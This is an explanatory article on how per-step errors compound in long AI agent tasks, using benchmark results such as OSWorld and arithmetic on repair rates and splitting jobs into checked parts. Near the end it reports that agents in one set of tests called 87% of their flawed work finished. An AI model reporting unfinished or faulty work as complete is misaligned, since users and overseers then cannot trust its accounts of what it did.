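An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long jobs, because more steps give it more chances to make one. Suppose each step has an independent 1% chance of an error that spoils the result. The chance of finishing *n* steps without such an error is 0.99ⁿ. That is 74% for 30 steps, which is close to GPT-5.4's score on OSWorld-Verified, but only 5% for 300 steps.

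Real agents catch some of their errors. If *e* is the chance of an error at each step and *r* is the share of errors that the agent repairs, the chance of success becomes:

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

With *e* still at 1%, repairs have these effects, leaving aside the extra steps they take:

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 30 steps | Success over 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 5% |
| 50% | 86% | 22% |
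| 80% | 94% | 55% |
| 90% | 97% | 74% |

An agent that goes from repairing 50% of its errors to 80% gains 8 points on the short tasks and 33 on the long ones. A test of short tasks can easily miss such an improvement, especially if about a tenth of its tasks are faulty and limit every strong agent's score. This may be why Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 scored almost the same on OSWorld-Verified but very differently on OSWorld 2.0. Agents also have plenty of room to do more repair, since XLANG Lab found that every model it analysed spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from mistakes and fixing them.

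The formula is only a rough guide. Opus 4.7 scored 78.0% on OSWorld-Verified, which the formula scales to about 7% over 318 steps. When it made one tool call at a time, it completed 13.9% of OSWorld 2.0, about twice the estimate.

One reason is that failed subgoals cluster in the same tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1% of the feasible subgoals in OSWorld-Pro. If each task had about nine subgoals and Sol failed them independently, it would complete only about half the tasks, but it completed 74.8%. One failure can also prevent later steps. For example, an agent that can't unpack an archive can't crop a picture inside it. One task may therefore contain several failed subgoals while most tasks contain none.

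The formula also treats every error as a slip at a single step, but some of the worst errors on OSWorld 2.0 aren't like that. An agent that misses a message about a new budget may carry out the next 200 steps perfectly and still order the wrong goods, which more accurate clicking wouldn't have prevented.

The arithmetic gives developers using GPT-5.4 a good reason to divide a long job into parts and check each one. With a 1% error rate per step and no repairs, a single run of the 300-step job succeeds about 5% of the time. If the developer splits the job into ten parts of 30 steps and lets the agent try each part up to three times, each part succeeds about 98% of the time (1 − 0.26³), and the whole job about 84% of the time.

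That calculation holds only if a failed part can be undone, failures are random, and the check catches every one of them. The property portals may come close to meeting these conditions. But if an agent misreads an invoice the same way each time, its failures aren't random. A person or a separate program also has to do the checking, since agents in Artificial Analysis's tests reported 87% of their flawed work as finished.
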